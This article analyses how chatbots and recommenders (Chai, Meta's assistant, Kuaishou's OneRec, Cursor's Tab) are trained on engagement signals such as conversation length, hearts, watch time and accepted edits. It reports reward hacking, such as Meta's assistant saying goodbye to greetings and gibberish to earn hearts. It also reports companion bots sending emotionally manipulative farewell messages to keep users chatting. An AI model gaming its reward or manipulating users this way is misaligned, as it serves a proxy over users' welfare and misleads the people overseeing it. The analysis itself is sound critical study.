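Conversation length is measured over the whole conversation, but training needs a reward for each reply. This is the credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning, and the two teams solved it in nearly opposite ways. Jaques and colleagues gave reply $n$ of $N$ a reward of $\gamma^{N-n}N$, so replies near the end of a long conversation earned the most. Irvine and colleagues counted the same replies as failures. The table shows a ten-reply conversation with $\gamma = 0.5$, the discount factor in the 2019 study, and $K = 2$.

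| Reply | User messages still to come | Label on Chai | Length reward in the 2019 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Chai's rule is closer to standard reinforcement learning, which credits an action with what happens after it. The 2019 rule gives the most credit to replies that were followed by almost no further conversation. Q-learning passes later rewards back to earlier steps, but this makes little difference here because the reward is halved for every token it is passed back, so after ten tokens only about a thousandth of it is left.

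Chai's labels have a different weakness. They count the last $K$ replies of every conversation as failures, however good the conversation was. The user may have said what they wanted to say, fallen asleep or reached their train stop. Users who did not pay could send at most 70 messages a day, and many of them spent all 70 in one conversation. If the app then cut them off, the labels would still count the last replies as unengaging.

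Much of this is harmless noise. The reward model only has to rank four replies to the same message, and a user who is about to get off a train will stop chatting whichever one appears. Such endings make the labels less informative, but they do not favour one kind of reply over another, and more data averages them out. This may partly explain why the results improved so steadily as the dataset grew. The team also tried blaming more of the final replies. Raising $K$ from 1 to 2 helped, but raising it further did not. The published paper still has a placeholder, "X%", where the size of the improvement should be.

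A different problem arises when the reply itself causes the conversation to end. Suppose that when users write that they feel better and are going to bed, 20% write again after the reply "Sleep well" and 60% write again after "Wait, there's something I never told you". A reward model that fits the data perfectly will score the second reply higher, and more data will only reinforce that ranking. If the chatbot writes a reply of that kind 10% of the time, choosing the highest-scoring of four candidates will show one to 34% of the users who say goodnight, and choosing from sixteen will show one to 81%.

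These numbers are invented, but companion apps do produce such replies. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) reports on a working paper that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School co-wrote about apps including Chai and Replika. Many of the apps answered farewells with emotionally manipulative messages, and users then stayed longer, in some cases with up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye. A reward for continuing the conversation would therefore favour such messages. This doesn't prove that the reward taught Chai's bots to send them, because a character's instructions or fiction in the training data could also be the cause. Other signals can have the opposite effect, as when rewarding hearts led Meta's assistant to end conversations.

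The labels also give heavy users more influence. The dataset has one row per reply, so a 100-reply conversation contributes ten times as many rows as a 10-reply one. With $K = 2$, 98% of replies in the longer conversation count as engaging, compared with 80% in the shorter one. The reward model therefore learns mostly from people who talk for a long time, whatever their reasons.

### Users' welfare and Chai's later work

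Neither team measured whether its chatbot was good for the people who used it. Jaques and colleagues asked paid strangers to rate a short chat, which gives some evidence of its quality but little of the effects of talking to a bot every evening. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find replies captivating talk for longer and come back. They did not ask users whether they were glad to have spent the extra time, or whether they felt more or less lonely after a month. They also did not report whether the additional use came from many people or from a few who already used the app heavily. The 30-day test had randomly assigned groups, so a questionnaire could have compared them if it also reached people who had stopped using the app.

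Chai's later work continued to measure engagement. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), which describes how to combine several chatbots in one conversation, concedes that retention may not match what is "of true interest". It also measures the average time that each visiting user spends. Chai Research's news page, *AI Post Training*, credits blending with a 30% improvement in retention.

In early 2025 Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, described the system in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*. Chai now generated 16 candidates for each reply. His example of a simple reward model was still one that predicts whether the user will respond. He estimated that a typical session lasted 90 minutes, compared with 70 on TikTok.

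The company had also started to collect explicit feedback by showing users two replies from different models and asking which was better. This cut the time needed to evaluate a model from 30 days to about three hours. Direct comparisons avoid having to guess why a conversation ended, but Beauchamp acknowledged that they can reward superficial changes. He said he could make any language model 20% funnier by training it to swear. He offered anecdotes about the benefits to users, such as people with eating disorders or depression who said the app had helped them. Those reports may well be true, but users who felt worse and left are less likely to write to the company.

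By July 2026 Chai AI (2026) was advertising annual revenue of $100 million, and Apple was reviewing its app. The company now applies reinforcement learning to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, and reports continued improvement from ten times as much computing power. Chai Research's *Applied Research* names "monetization and engagement" as the metrics that rise when its AI gets better.

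Chai is not unusual in this. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of another social chatbot, reports a live test for every model update. The tests mainly measure success by how many users engage with the bot and how much they engage.

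## Meta's assistant trained on heart reactions

Chai labelled the last replies of every conversation as failures. Users of Meta's AI assistant, however, tend to leave hearts on the last replies. When Han and colleagues trained the assistant to earn more hearts, it learned to say goodbye more often.

About one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They compared how well hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down predicted retention, defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after first using the assistant. Their regression controlled for first-day activity, such as the number of prompts and image requests. When the share of first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. For the same difference in share, the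 odds were 5% higher with thumbs-up and 7% lower with thumbs-down.

This is weak evidence for the choice. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average heart rate. The largest gain in the live test raised the rate from 0.1% to 0.128%. In the regression, an increase of that size goes with about 0.02% higher odds of staying. Liking the assistant may also lead people both to give hearts and to stay, in which case earning more hearts would not make anyone stay.

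### A million examples

A random million messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts, and a reward model could be right 99.9% of the time by predicting that nobody gives one. The team therefore raised the share of messages with a heart to 10%, using 100,000 with a heart and 900,000 without. Each example held up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message, the reply and a label for whether the reply received a heart. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict the label.

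Enriching the data inflates the model's predictions because it raises the share of replies with a heart from 0.1% to 10%. A reply with a predicted 10% chance of a heart would really get one about once in a thousand times. This should not harm the ranking of replies, which is what best-of-N needs.

On 5,000 later conversations, the model scored a reply that had received a heart above one that had not in 85% of random pairs. Some of that accuracy probably comes from recognising the kind of conversation, since people give more hearts in personal chats. This does not help the model choose between two replies to the same message. On a public dataset, the team found that a model trained on single labelled replies was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than a model trained on pairs. But annotators had judged every pair in that dataset, whereas nearly all satisfied users of Meta's assistant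 leave no heart.

The reward model was poor at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers. It also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely reward a refusal. Filtering out such examples helped little, so the team left them in and relied on a separate safety reward.

### Hearts, helpfulness and safety

The assistant, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, was trained on three tasks at once. A helpfulness reward model, trained on annotators' comparisons, scored replies to instructions and reasoning problems. A safety reward model scored replies to adversarial requests, and the heart model scored replies to ordinary user messages. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a "moderate" one and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one.

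In the live test, Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness and safety figures in the table come from offline tests.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
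| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is 52%. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, which is generous to the aggressive version.

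The fall may seem odd, because the team had generally found that hearts and helpfulness went together. They attribute it to a fixed training budget, in which more training towards hearts leaves less for everything else.

The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users had also given many of the hearts in the training data.

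### How the assistant learned to say goodbye

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. After training, the share of replies containing "bye" nearly tripled in the moderate version and almost quadrupled in the aggressive one. Both versions also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question, such as an offer of further help.

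Sometimes the assistant said goodbye when it made no sense to, most often when the user's message was unclear or contained no instruction. When one user greeted the assistant, it replied that it had been nice to chat and wished them a wonderful day. Another user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version said goodbye each time.

Goodbyes and hearts were correlated in the logs because, when a conversation has gone well and the user is leaving, the assistant says goodbye and the user may leave a heart for the help. Adding a goodbye to a conversation that has only just begun does not make it a good one. But the reward model only had to predict hearts in the logs, and "bye" helped it do that whatever the reason for the correlation. The assistant was then trained to raise its score from the reward model. For each prompt, it wrote four replies and learned from the one with the highest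 score. Whenever that reply contained a goodbye, goodbyes became more likely in the next set of four.

The reward model's input included the whole conversation, so it could have learned that goodbyes get hearts only at the end. But the older assistant presumably said few misplaced goodbyes, so there was little evidence of how people react to them. That evidence would also have been weak, because a reply that annoys the user gets the same label, 0, as 99.9% of all other messages. A misplaced goodbye therefore loses only the tiny chance of a heart that another reply would have had.

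Follow-up questions present a related problem. If the assistant asks what kind of recipe the user wants, any heart will probably go to the recipe and not to the question that made it a good one. *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's report on the social chatbots it runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes the same pattern with thumbs-up. Users reacted to the final answer and not to the early clarifying questions, so a model trained on their reactions favoured long answers over clarifying questions.

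The same report may help explain why the goodbyes repeated. Its team removed all emojis from the reward model's input, yet the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They concluded that a chatbot copies and amplifies the style of earlier turns. An assistant that has said "bye" once may therefore be more likely to say it again.

The lower weight made the habit of saying goodbye rarer but did not remove it. Repeated goodbyes appeared only in the aggressive version, where Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking. They report none in the moderate version, but their comparison of it with the baseline includes a greeting answered with a farewell, which they call "reward-hacky".

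### What the extra hearts consist of

The word "bye" accounts for little of the 28% increase. If messages containing it were still twice as likely to receive a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the overall rate of heart reactions by only about 2%. Warmer wording and farewells without "bye" must account for most of the rest.

Part of the gain may also come from the team's metric, which divides hearts by prompts. If a user leaves one heart at the end of every conversation and the assistant closes conversations after eight messages instead of ten, the heart rate rises by 25%, although the user gives no more hearts than before. The study does not report conversation length or hearts per user, so the size of this effect is unknown. Conversations would have to be 22% shorter for this effect to explain the whole 28% gain.

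### Predicting live tests

The team also wanted to use the heart model to judge new versions of the assistant before any user saw them. They took ten earlier versions, had the model score each one's answers to the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the average scores with the changes in the rate of heart reactions measured in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99, and the published plot omits the numbers on its axes, so readers can't see how large the errors were.

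Meta had not trained any of these ten versions directly to earn hearts, and nothing had pushed them towards replies that the reward model overrates. Training on the reward model's scores does push a model towards such replies, so the correlation may not hold for versions trained to earn hearts.

For the two versions that Meta trained this way, the forecast was fairly accurate. The average predicted heart rate rose by 18% and 33%, compared with 9.7% and 28% in the live test, and both forecasts fall within the team's margins of error. The predicted heart rate was still a poor measure of the assistant's quality, because a company that released the version with the highest score would have chosen the aggressive one, which sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still sending messages. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using the score only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual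 accuracy and safety.

In other cases, the forecast itself was wrong. For version 12 of its social chatbot, the *CharacterFlywheel* team used a reward model to compare the new version's replies to users' messages with those of the previous version. The new replies won 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50–65%, but use per active user fell by 2.9% in the live test. The new version had won only 43.7% of comparisons on a second set of conversations, from internal testers, which was a warning sign. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a sign of over-optimisation. This reward model had learned mainly from annotators' preferences, so the risk is not limited to models trained on heart reactions.

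*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath et al., 2026) tested such forecasts more strictly, using predictions that Meta had computed before each live test began. The paper's classifier predicts whether a user will return within six hours. It did reasonably well on 286 earlier comparisons between versions of an assistant, with only eight confident predictions in the wrong direction. In the next five experiments, it got the direction wrong in all 22 comparisons between models of different capability levels.

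A formula that combined the classifier's score with three other features, including whether the new model was at a higher or lower capability level, corrected all of these errors. In eight later experiments with 113 comparisons, it made no confident predictions in the wrong direction, while the classifier alone made 31. For models at the same level, though, the formula was not clearly better than the classifier. A method's good record on one kind of model change is therefore little evidence that it will work on the next kind. GitHub's results for code suggestions are similarly mixed. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares offline measures with A/B tests and does not find a validated way to rank models offline.

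### How certain the gains are

Han and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.034 for the moderate version's 9.7% gain and about four in a billion for the aggressive version's 28% gain. Both calculations treat every prompt as an independent trial, but Meta randomised users rather than prompts, and one user can send many prompts. Someone who has given one heart is more likely than most to give another, so a million prompts from 100,000 people contain less information than a million prompts from a million people.

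Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give the correction for the simplest case. If every user sends $m$ prompts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same user, the variance of the average grows by the factor

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

The 9.7% gain stops being significant at the usual 5% level if the variance is 17% larger than the team assumed. With ten prompts per user, a correlation of 0.02 would cause that increase. The 28% gain would lose significance only if the variance were nine times as large as assumed, which would take a correlation of 0.88 with ten prompts per user, or 0.16 with fifty.

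Uneven use makes the problem worse. *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (Bakshy and Eckles, 2013) shows that the size of the problem depends on how many observations come from the same user as a typical observation. If half of the users send one prompt and the other half send 19, users send ten on average, but the average prompt comes from someone who sent about 18. The usual solution is to estimate the variance from each user's totals, as *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) explains.

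Even without those totals, the 28% gain is very probably real, but the 9.7% gain is uncertain on its own. The 9.7% gain is more believable because the larger weight produced a larger gain.

### The proposed remedies

The team limited the damage by trying several weights and favouring the moderate version. They also propose rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of giving each reward a weight. They expect the helpfulness model to give a goodbye a high score when the user is leaving and a low score when it keeps recurring. This addresses a gap in the original set-up, where the three rewards had separate sets of prompts, so a goodbye that scored well for hearts did not also have to score well for helpfulness. The team has not reported a test of the idea. Their other suggestions include cleaner training data, firm limits on known hacks, better tools for seeing how a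 model's behaviour has changed, and signals such as retention or trust.

Han and colleagues say they do not claim to optimise users' actual satisfaction, and call hearts "practical proxies" for it. Their only evidence that hearts reflect lasting satisfaction is the correlation with retention, and they do not report whether retention rose in the live test.

*CharacterFlywheel* later tested predicted hearts and several other signals for Meta's social chatbots, but kept only the predictions of whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up. Thumbs-up had the same weakness as hearts, because users tended to give it at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. *CharacterFlywheel* therefore used the two signals only to help choose which replies the chatbot should imitate, and not as direct rewards in reinforcement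 learning.

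## Kuaishou's generative video recommender trained on watch time

Hearts on Meta's assistant are rare, but a short-video app records how long each video stays on the screen, so every viewing produces a signal. Kuaishou, a Chinese company whose apps have about 400 million daily users, trains a generative recommender called OneRec on these viewing times. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), by the company's OneRec team, describes the first version, which learned from a reward model. The team's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a second version that learns from viewing times directly.

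Kuaishou's researchers had already explained why they put watch time first in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Zhan and colleagues, 2022). They point out that every view produces watch time and that it reflects attention, which companies compete for. They consider a mild loss of shares or comments acceptable because people can share and comment on several platforms. This commercial argument does not depend on whether viewers are glad they watched.

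### Generating a video in three tokens

YouTube's recommender gave each of several million videos its own probability. Kuaishou has billions of videos, too many for that, so OneRec identifies each one by three tokens. The system summarises each video as a list of numbers, based on its caption, speech, images and the other videos its viewers watch. It sorts all videos into 8,192 groups with similar numbers, and a video's group becomes its first token. It then subtracts the group's average from each video's numbers and sorts the remainders into another 8,192 groups, which gives the second token. Repeating this step gives the third. Three tokens allow about 550 billion identifiers.

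The model takes in a user's profile and viewing history and generates the three tokens in order, as a language model generates words. Because each video has only three tokens, importance weights are far more manageable than for long texts.

OneRec first learns to predict the videos that Kuaishou's older recommender showed, which can only teach it to imitate that system. The first version then used reinforcement learning with a reward model that predicted a mixture of clicks, likes, comments and viewing. In a live test, this version matched the older system on stay time, the time people spend in the app. When the reward model also chose among the generated videos, as in best-of-N, stay time rose by 0.54% on the main app and 1.24% on Kuaishou Lite.

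### Adjusting watch time for length

Raw watch time favours long videos because there is more of them to watch. Someone who gives up on a five-minute video after one minute has still watched it for longer than a 25-second clip they saw to the end. A recommender rewarded for each second watched would therefore learn to show long videos, whether or not people liked them.

OneRec-V2 compares each viewing with the same user's earlier viewings of videos of similar length. It groups videos into ranges that widen with length, such as 16–32 seconds and 256–512 seconds. If $P$ is the set of the user's earlier viewing times in the relevant range, a viewing of $p_i$ seconds gets the score

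$$q_i = \frac{\text{number of times in } P \text{ that are at most } p_i}{\text{number of times in } P}.$$

Here is an invented example with ten earlier viewings in each range.

| | 25-second clip | Five-minute video |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds watched | 24 | 60 |
| Earlier viewings in this range, in seconds | 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15, 18, 22, 26 | 5, 10, 20, 45, 70, 90, 120, 180, 240, 300 |
| Score | 0.9 | 0.4 |

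The long video has two and a half times the watch time but a lower score. The comparison also removes some differences between users, because a habit of watching nearly everything to the end does not raise a user's scores.

However, the score does not measure whether the user liked any of the videos. A bored user's longest viewings still score close to 1. A clip that withholds a promised surprise until the last second will also score well, even if the surprise disappoints. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), a study of preferences for short videos, notes that surveys can reveal interest that watch time, likes and shares miss. Adjusting watch time for video length does not recover that information.

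### Dislikes and skips

OneRec-V2 turns each score into one of three rewards. A viewing gets +1 if its score is in the top quarter of the current training batch and the user did not explicitly dislike the video. An explicit dislike gets −1, and everything else gets 0. In the example, a cut-off of 0.75 would give the clip +1 and the long video 0.

A video that the user swipes away after half a second gets 0, the same as one watched for a typical length of time. Neither directly affects this part of the training, but the skipped video can still lose probability when the model raises the probability of others.

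Explicit dislikes are clearer than skips but much less common. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) examined a month of data from 27,000 Kuaishou users who watched about 32 million videos. Only about 29% of the users gave any negative feedback, such as pressing "Do not recommend" or "Report", so most users would never have triggered the −1.

Skips are plentiful but ambiguous. *Beyond Positive Signals* (2026) describes user histories with hundreds of them. *GISTBench* (2026), a benchmark for inferring people's interests, lists momentary disinterest, fatigue with a type of content and a poor fit with the situation as possible reasons for skipping. Someone who skips several cooking videos may still like cooking. Swiping is also the normal way to reach the next video in a feed, so a swipe is hard to interpret without the viewing time.

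Some music services do use skips as negative feedback. Mei, Bembom and Ehmann (2024), in *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization*, trained a recommender for the internet radio service Pandora on data with 13 skips and one thumbs-down for every four thumbs-up. They hid a song that a listener had liked and trained the model to rank it above one the listener had rejected. For the rejected song, they preferred one given a thumbs-down on the same station and day, then one skipped on that station and day. If the listener had rejected nothing suitable, they used a random song.

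The researchers tested the model on pairs of songs from the same station, one with a thumbs-up and one with a thumbs-down. Replacing the rejected songs with random ones lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. The model learns little from random songs because they usually come from another genre and are easy to tell apart from the liked song. Comparing songs from one station, often on one day, also removes some other reasons for a skip, such as being in the mood for a different kind of music.

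The 6.3 points combine the effects of skips and thumbs-down, so the effect of skips alone is unknown. Mei and colleagues also warn that a skip is not always negative. But about a third of Pandora's users skipped songs and never gave a thumbs-up, and a recommender that ignored skips would have had little feedback from them to learn from. In Matveev and colleagues' music recommender, a skipped track earns less reward than a finished one, but never a negative reward.

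### Why disliked videos can destabilise training

Suppose that a token had probability $q$ when the system showed a video and has probability $p$ now. With reward $A$, the basic off-policy objective is $A\,p/q$. The network produces a score for each possible token, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Raising a token's score slightly changes its probability at the rate $p(1-p)$, so the update pushes the score with strength

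$$A\,\frac{p}{q}\,(1-p).$$

If the old model gave a disliked token a probability of 0.1% and the current one gives it 5%, the ratio is 50 and the push is −47.5, which can outweigh dozens of ordinary records.

PPO, the method Meta used for its advertisements, limits updates by clipping the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one. Typically, a success stops affecting the update once the ratio exceeds 1.2, and a failure once it falls below 0.8, because the model has already moved far enough in the right direction. PPO does not limit the ratio for a failure that has become more likely, which is the dangerous case here, so the first OneRec capped that ratio as well.

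*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* argues that a cap is not enough, because the gradient can explode even when the ratio is 1. The gradient with respect to the probability contains the factor $1/p$, which is 1,000 for a token with probability 0.1%. But the network adjusts scores, and at such low probabilities a change in the score has little effect on the probability. This cancels the large factor and leaves a push of $-(1-p)$, or −0.999, on the score. The push does not explode, but it stays at almost full strength, so training keeps lowering the score of a disliked token even when the model would hardly ever choose it.

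For a disliked video, Gradient-Bounded Policy Optimization (GBPO), the objective in OneRec-V2, changes the denominator under $p$ to the larger of $q$ and $1-p$, and treats it as a constant when calculating the gradient. This limits the push to at most $p$, as in an ordinary yes-or-no classifier trained on a "no".

| Probability now | Probability when shown | Push with the plain ratio | Push with GBPO |
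|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | −0.999 | −0.001 |
| 5% | 0.1% | −47.5 | −0.05 |

For a success, GBPO divides by the larger of $q$ and $p$, so the ratio never exceeds 1. A success can get less weight if the new model is less likely than the old one to choose that video, but it never gets extra weight because the old model rarely showed the video. YouTube allowed such records up to about 20 times their normal weight.

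Negative examples had already caused harm in the first OneRec. After reinforcement learning, more than half of the identifiers it generated matched no video. The team's explanation is that when training lowers one output's probability, most of the lost probability goes to the output that was already most likely, leaving other valid tokens about as unlikely as invalid ones. They added a reward for valid identifiers. When they applied it only to the five most probable of 128 outputs, those five soon became valid, but the share of valid outputs among all 128 rose and then fell. Applying it to five random outputs instead raised the overall share to 95%.

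In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GBPO against five other methods on public reviews from the games shop Steam, training a recommender three times with each method. They measured accuracy as the share of users whose next game appeared in the top ten recommendations, and counted a run as collapsed if accuracy fell more than two percentage points from its best level. Every run with the other five methods collapsed, while none of the GBPO runs did. GBPO's accuracy was 9.0%, similar to the 8.7–9.1% that the others reached before collapsing. Its advantage is therefore stability, which matters most for a company like Kuaishou that trains continuously on new data.

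These experiments used a fixed reward model that marked 27 of every 32 candidates as negative, whereas explicit dislikes at Kuaishou are rare. The OneRec-V2 team compared gradients but did not report a live test of GBPO against another objective, so GBPO's contribution to the live results is unknown.

### Old data and the model's own data

When OneRec shows a video, the system can record the probability it gave that video. The older recommender has several stages, and the team could not calculate its probability of showing a particular video. For videos the older recommender showed, they set the logging probability equal to OneRec's current probability, which makes the ratio between the two 1.

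YouTube estimated its missing probabilities, but Kuaishou's shortcut leaves the successes uncorrected, so videos that the older system showed often have more influence.

By the time of the V2 experiments, OneRec was handling 25% of requests, so the team could test the effect of adding OneRec's data to the training set. They trained one version only on feedback from the older system and another on a mixture that included OneRec's recommendations, using about the same number of examples for each. Some of the recommendations in the mixture came from the test model itself, so this training was partly on-policy. The table shows changes on the main app relative to the first OneRec.

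| | Older system's data only | With OneRec's own data |
|---|---|---|
| Stay time | +0.17% | +0.23% |
| Watch time | +1.05% | +0.65% |
| Videos viewed | −0.90% | +0.72% |
| Likes | −0.19% | +2.90% |
| Comments | −4.98% | +6.39% |
| Forwards | −2.16% | +3.43% |

When OneRec was trained only on the older system's data, people watched for longer but opened fewer videos and commented less. Adding OneRec's own data reversed those losses, although watch time rose by less. Results on Kuaishou Lite followed the same pattern for watch time, videos viewed and comments. This supports learning from the model's own recommendations, since both versions used the same reward, which did not include comments or likes. But OneRec's data also came with known probabilities, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having the right videos in the data from the effect of weighting them correctly.

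The size of the benefit is uncertain because the team gives no margins of error. *PROMISE* (2026) reports a later Kuaishou test with about 20 million users per group, where the 95% interval for total app time was +0.04% to +0.20%. If the uncertainty here were similar, the two versions' stay times would be indistinguishable. Another table in the V2 report describes a version with the same setting as the one in the right-hand column, but its comments rose by only 0.94%. This 5.5-point gap between two results for supposedly the same method is about half the 11.4-point difference between the two columns.

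### Reward hacking without a reward model

The OneRec-V2 team argues that rewards based on user feedback avoid reward hacking. This is true of one kind of hacking, in which the policy finds outputs that the reward model overrates, as Meta's assistant did with goodbyes. If a video earns a reward only after a real person watches it, the policy gains nothing by exploiting a reward model's errors.

In one experiment with the first OneRec, the reward was the predicted probability that the user would view the video. Training on candidates from the current policy instead of a fixed earlier model raised the predicted reward by 5.6%, but the gain in stay time only rose from 1.51% to 1.56%. The team attributed this to "slight reward hacking".

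However, real feedback does not stop a policy from exploiting the difference between what a company measures and what it wants. With 32 candidates per request, the same kind of reward changed the first OneRec's results relative to the older recommender as follows.

| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | +1.62% | +3.17% |
| Stay time | −0.10% | +0.39% |
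| Videos viewed | −4.18% | −9.87% |

Viewers did watch for longer, so this was not just an error in the predictions. OneRec-V2 showed a smaller trade-off in the same direction when it was trained on real viewing times from the older system's data.

It is unclear whether this trade is bad for users. The team behind the first OneRec warns that a large fall in videos viewed may mean poorer recommendations. People may be enjoying each video more, as YouTube's researchers concluded from a similar result, or they may be taking longer to find out that a video isn't worth watching.

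The V2 team also compared rewards from a reward model, from user feedback, and from a hybrid of both. All three versions used the new architecture, and changes are again relative to the first OneRec on the main app.

| | Reward model | User feedback | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay time | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Watch time | +0.54% | +0.61% | +0.12% |
| Likes | +6.55% | +2.44% | +7.01% |
| Comments | +15.47% | +0.94% | +8.76% |
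| Forwards | +12.02% | +0.80% | +5.27% |

The reward-model version produced nearly the same stay time as the feedback version and many more likes, comments and forwards from real users, so these results do not show that it was reward hacking. The team attributes the difference to the reward model combining several objectives, while the feedback reward depends mainly on viewing time. Each version therefore became better at what it was rewarded for, and the comparison provides no evidence that real feedback is harder to exploit.

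### Side effects and later versions

For the final test, the team used a larger model trained only on user feedback. Stay time rose by 0.47% on the main app and 0.74% on Kuaishou Lite. According to *SWIM* (2026), which tests another part of Kuaishou's recommender, people spend more than two hours a day on the main app, so a 0.47% rise is at least about 34 seconds a day per person.

In that test, OneRec-V2 handled only some of the test group's requests. In a smaller test, it handled all of them. Comments on the main app rose by 29%, but views of cold-start videos, which are new and have little viewing history, fell by 45%. A measure of how tightly recommendations cluster rose by 12%. The team acknowledges this as a critical challenge. A new video has had little chance to earn rewards, so a policy that learns from past successes can easily recommend it too rarely.

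The first OneRec had a related problem with content farms, which repost and cut up other people's videos. Without filters, it showed more of their videos than the older system had. Training on viewing behaviour alone had not led the model to avoid such videos, so the team lowered the reward for them once they exceeded a chosen share. This reduced their exposure by 9.6% without noticeably changing watch time or stay time.

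The two reports give only engagement metrics as outcomes for users: time in the app, time watching, videos viewed, likes, follows, comments, saves, forwards and a seven-day measure of continued use. Neither report includes a survey, so it is unclear whether users were glad to have stayed longer. The extra comments might be enthusiastic or angry. The V2 team says that its reward relies on rules linking short-term and long-term returns, and hopes that later versions will optimise long-term value directly.

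*PIT* (2026), a February paper on personalised video identifiers, still used OneRec-V2 as the production baseline at Kuaishou. The paper's main measures are stay time and seven-day use. In June the OneRec team published *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), about a model that writes out its reasoning about a user's interests before choosing an item. The model is too slow to answer every request live, so Kuaishou runs it in advance for part of its advertising and uses OneRec when no result is ready. In *Multi-Decoder OneRec*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use several decoders, the parts of the network that generate identifiers, to serve several objectives.

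*ConAlign* (2026) tries to recover user interests that biased training data has suppressed. In a live test on Kuaishou, recommendations became more varied and the number of daily users rose by 0.07%, while watch time did not change significantly. The rise was small, but it suggests that Kuaishou can bring people back without getting them to watch for longer.

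## Cursor's coding models trained on accepted and rejected suggestions

Watch time reveals little about whether viewers were glad to have watched. Accepting a suggested code edit is a much closer sign of what the user wants, because programmers put the edit into their own program and have to deal with any problems it causes. The company behind the code editor Cursor has trained two models on such signals. Tab predicts the programmer's next edit. Composer is an agent that carries out a whole request by reading files, changing code and running commands. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, after the work described here, and renamed the editor Grok Build in November (Ehsan, *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, 2026).

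### A reward that sets a threshold

Cursor's Tab model runs whenever the programmer types or moves the cursor. If it shows a suggestion, the programmer can accept it with the Tab key or ignore it. The model has to learn when to show nothing, because wrong suggestions are distracting and the code on the screen sometimes doesn't contain enough information for anyone to guess the next edit.

GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, had used a separate filter for this. According to Jackson and colleagues, the filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's team wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions, because it already had a much richer representation of the code than the filter's 11 features provided.

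They explain their solution with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

At a 40% chance of acceptance, the expected reward is $0.30 - 0.15 = 0.15$, which is better than the 0 for making no suggestion. At 10%, it is $0.075 - 0.225 = -0.15$, so making no suggestion is better. A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%.

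Without the penalty, if acceptance earned 1 and everything else 0, even a suggestion with a 1% chance of acceptance would earn more on average than showing nothing, and Tab would learn to interrupt at every keystroke. A developer can set any threshold $\tau$ by rewarding acceptance with $1-\tau$ and rejection with $-\tau$. The threshold reflects a judgement about programmers' time. At 25%, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones.

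Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code to suggest more. Size matters because a closing bracket is easy to get right but saves only one keystroke. GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that it first optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep. However, an early version trained with reinforcement learning padded its code with comments until GitHub penalised unnecessary ones.

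### New data every two hours

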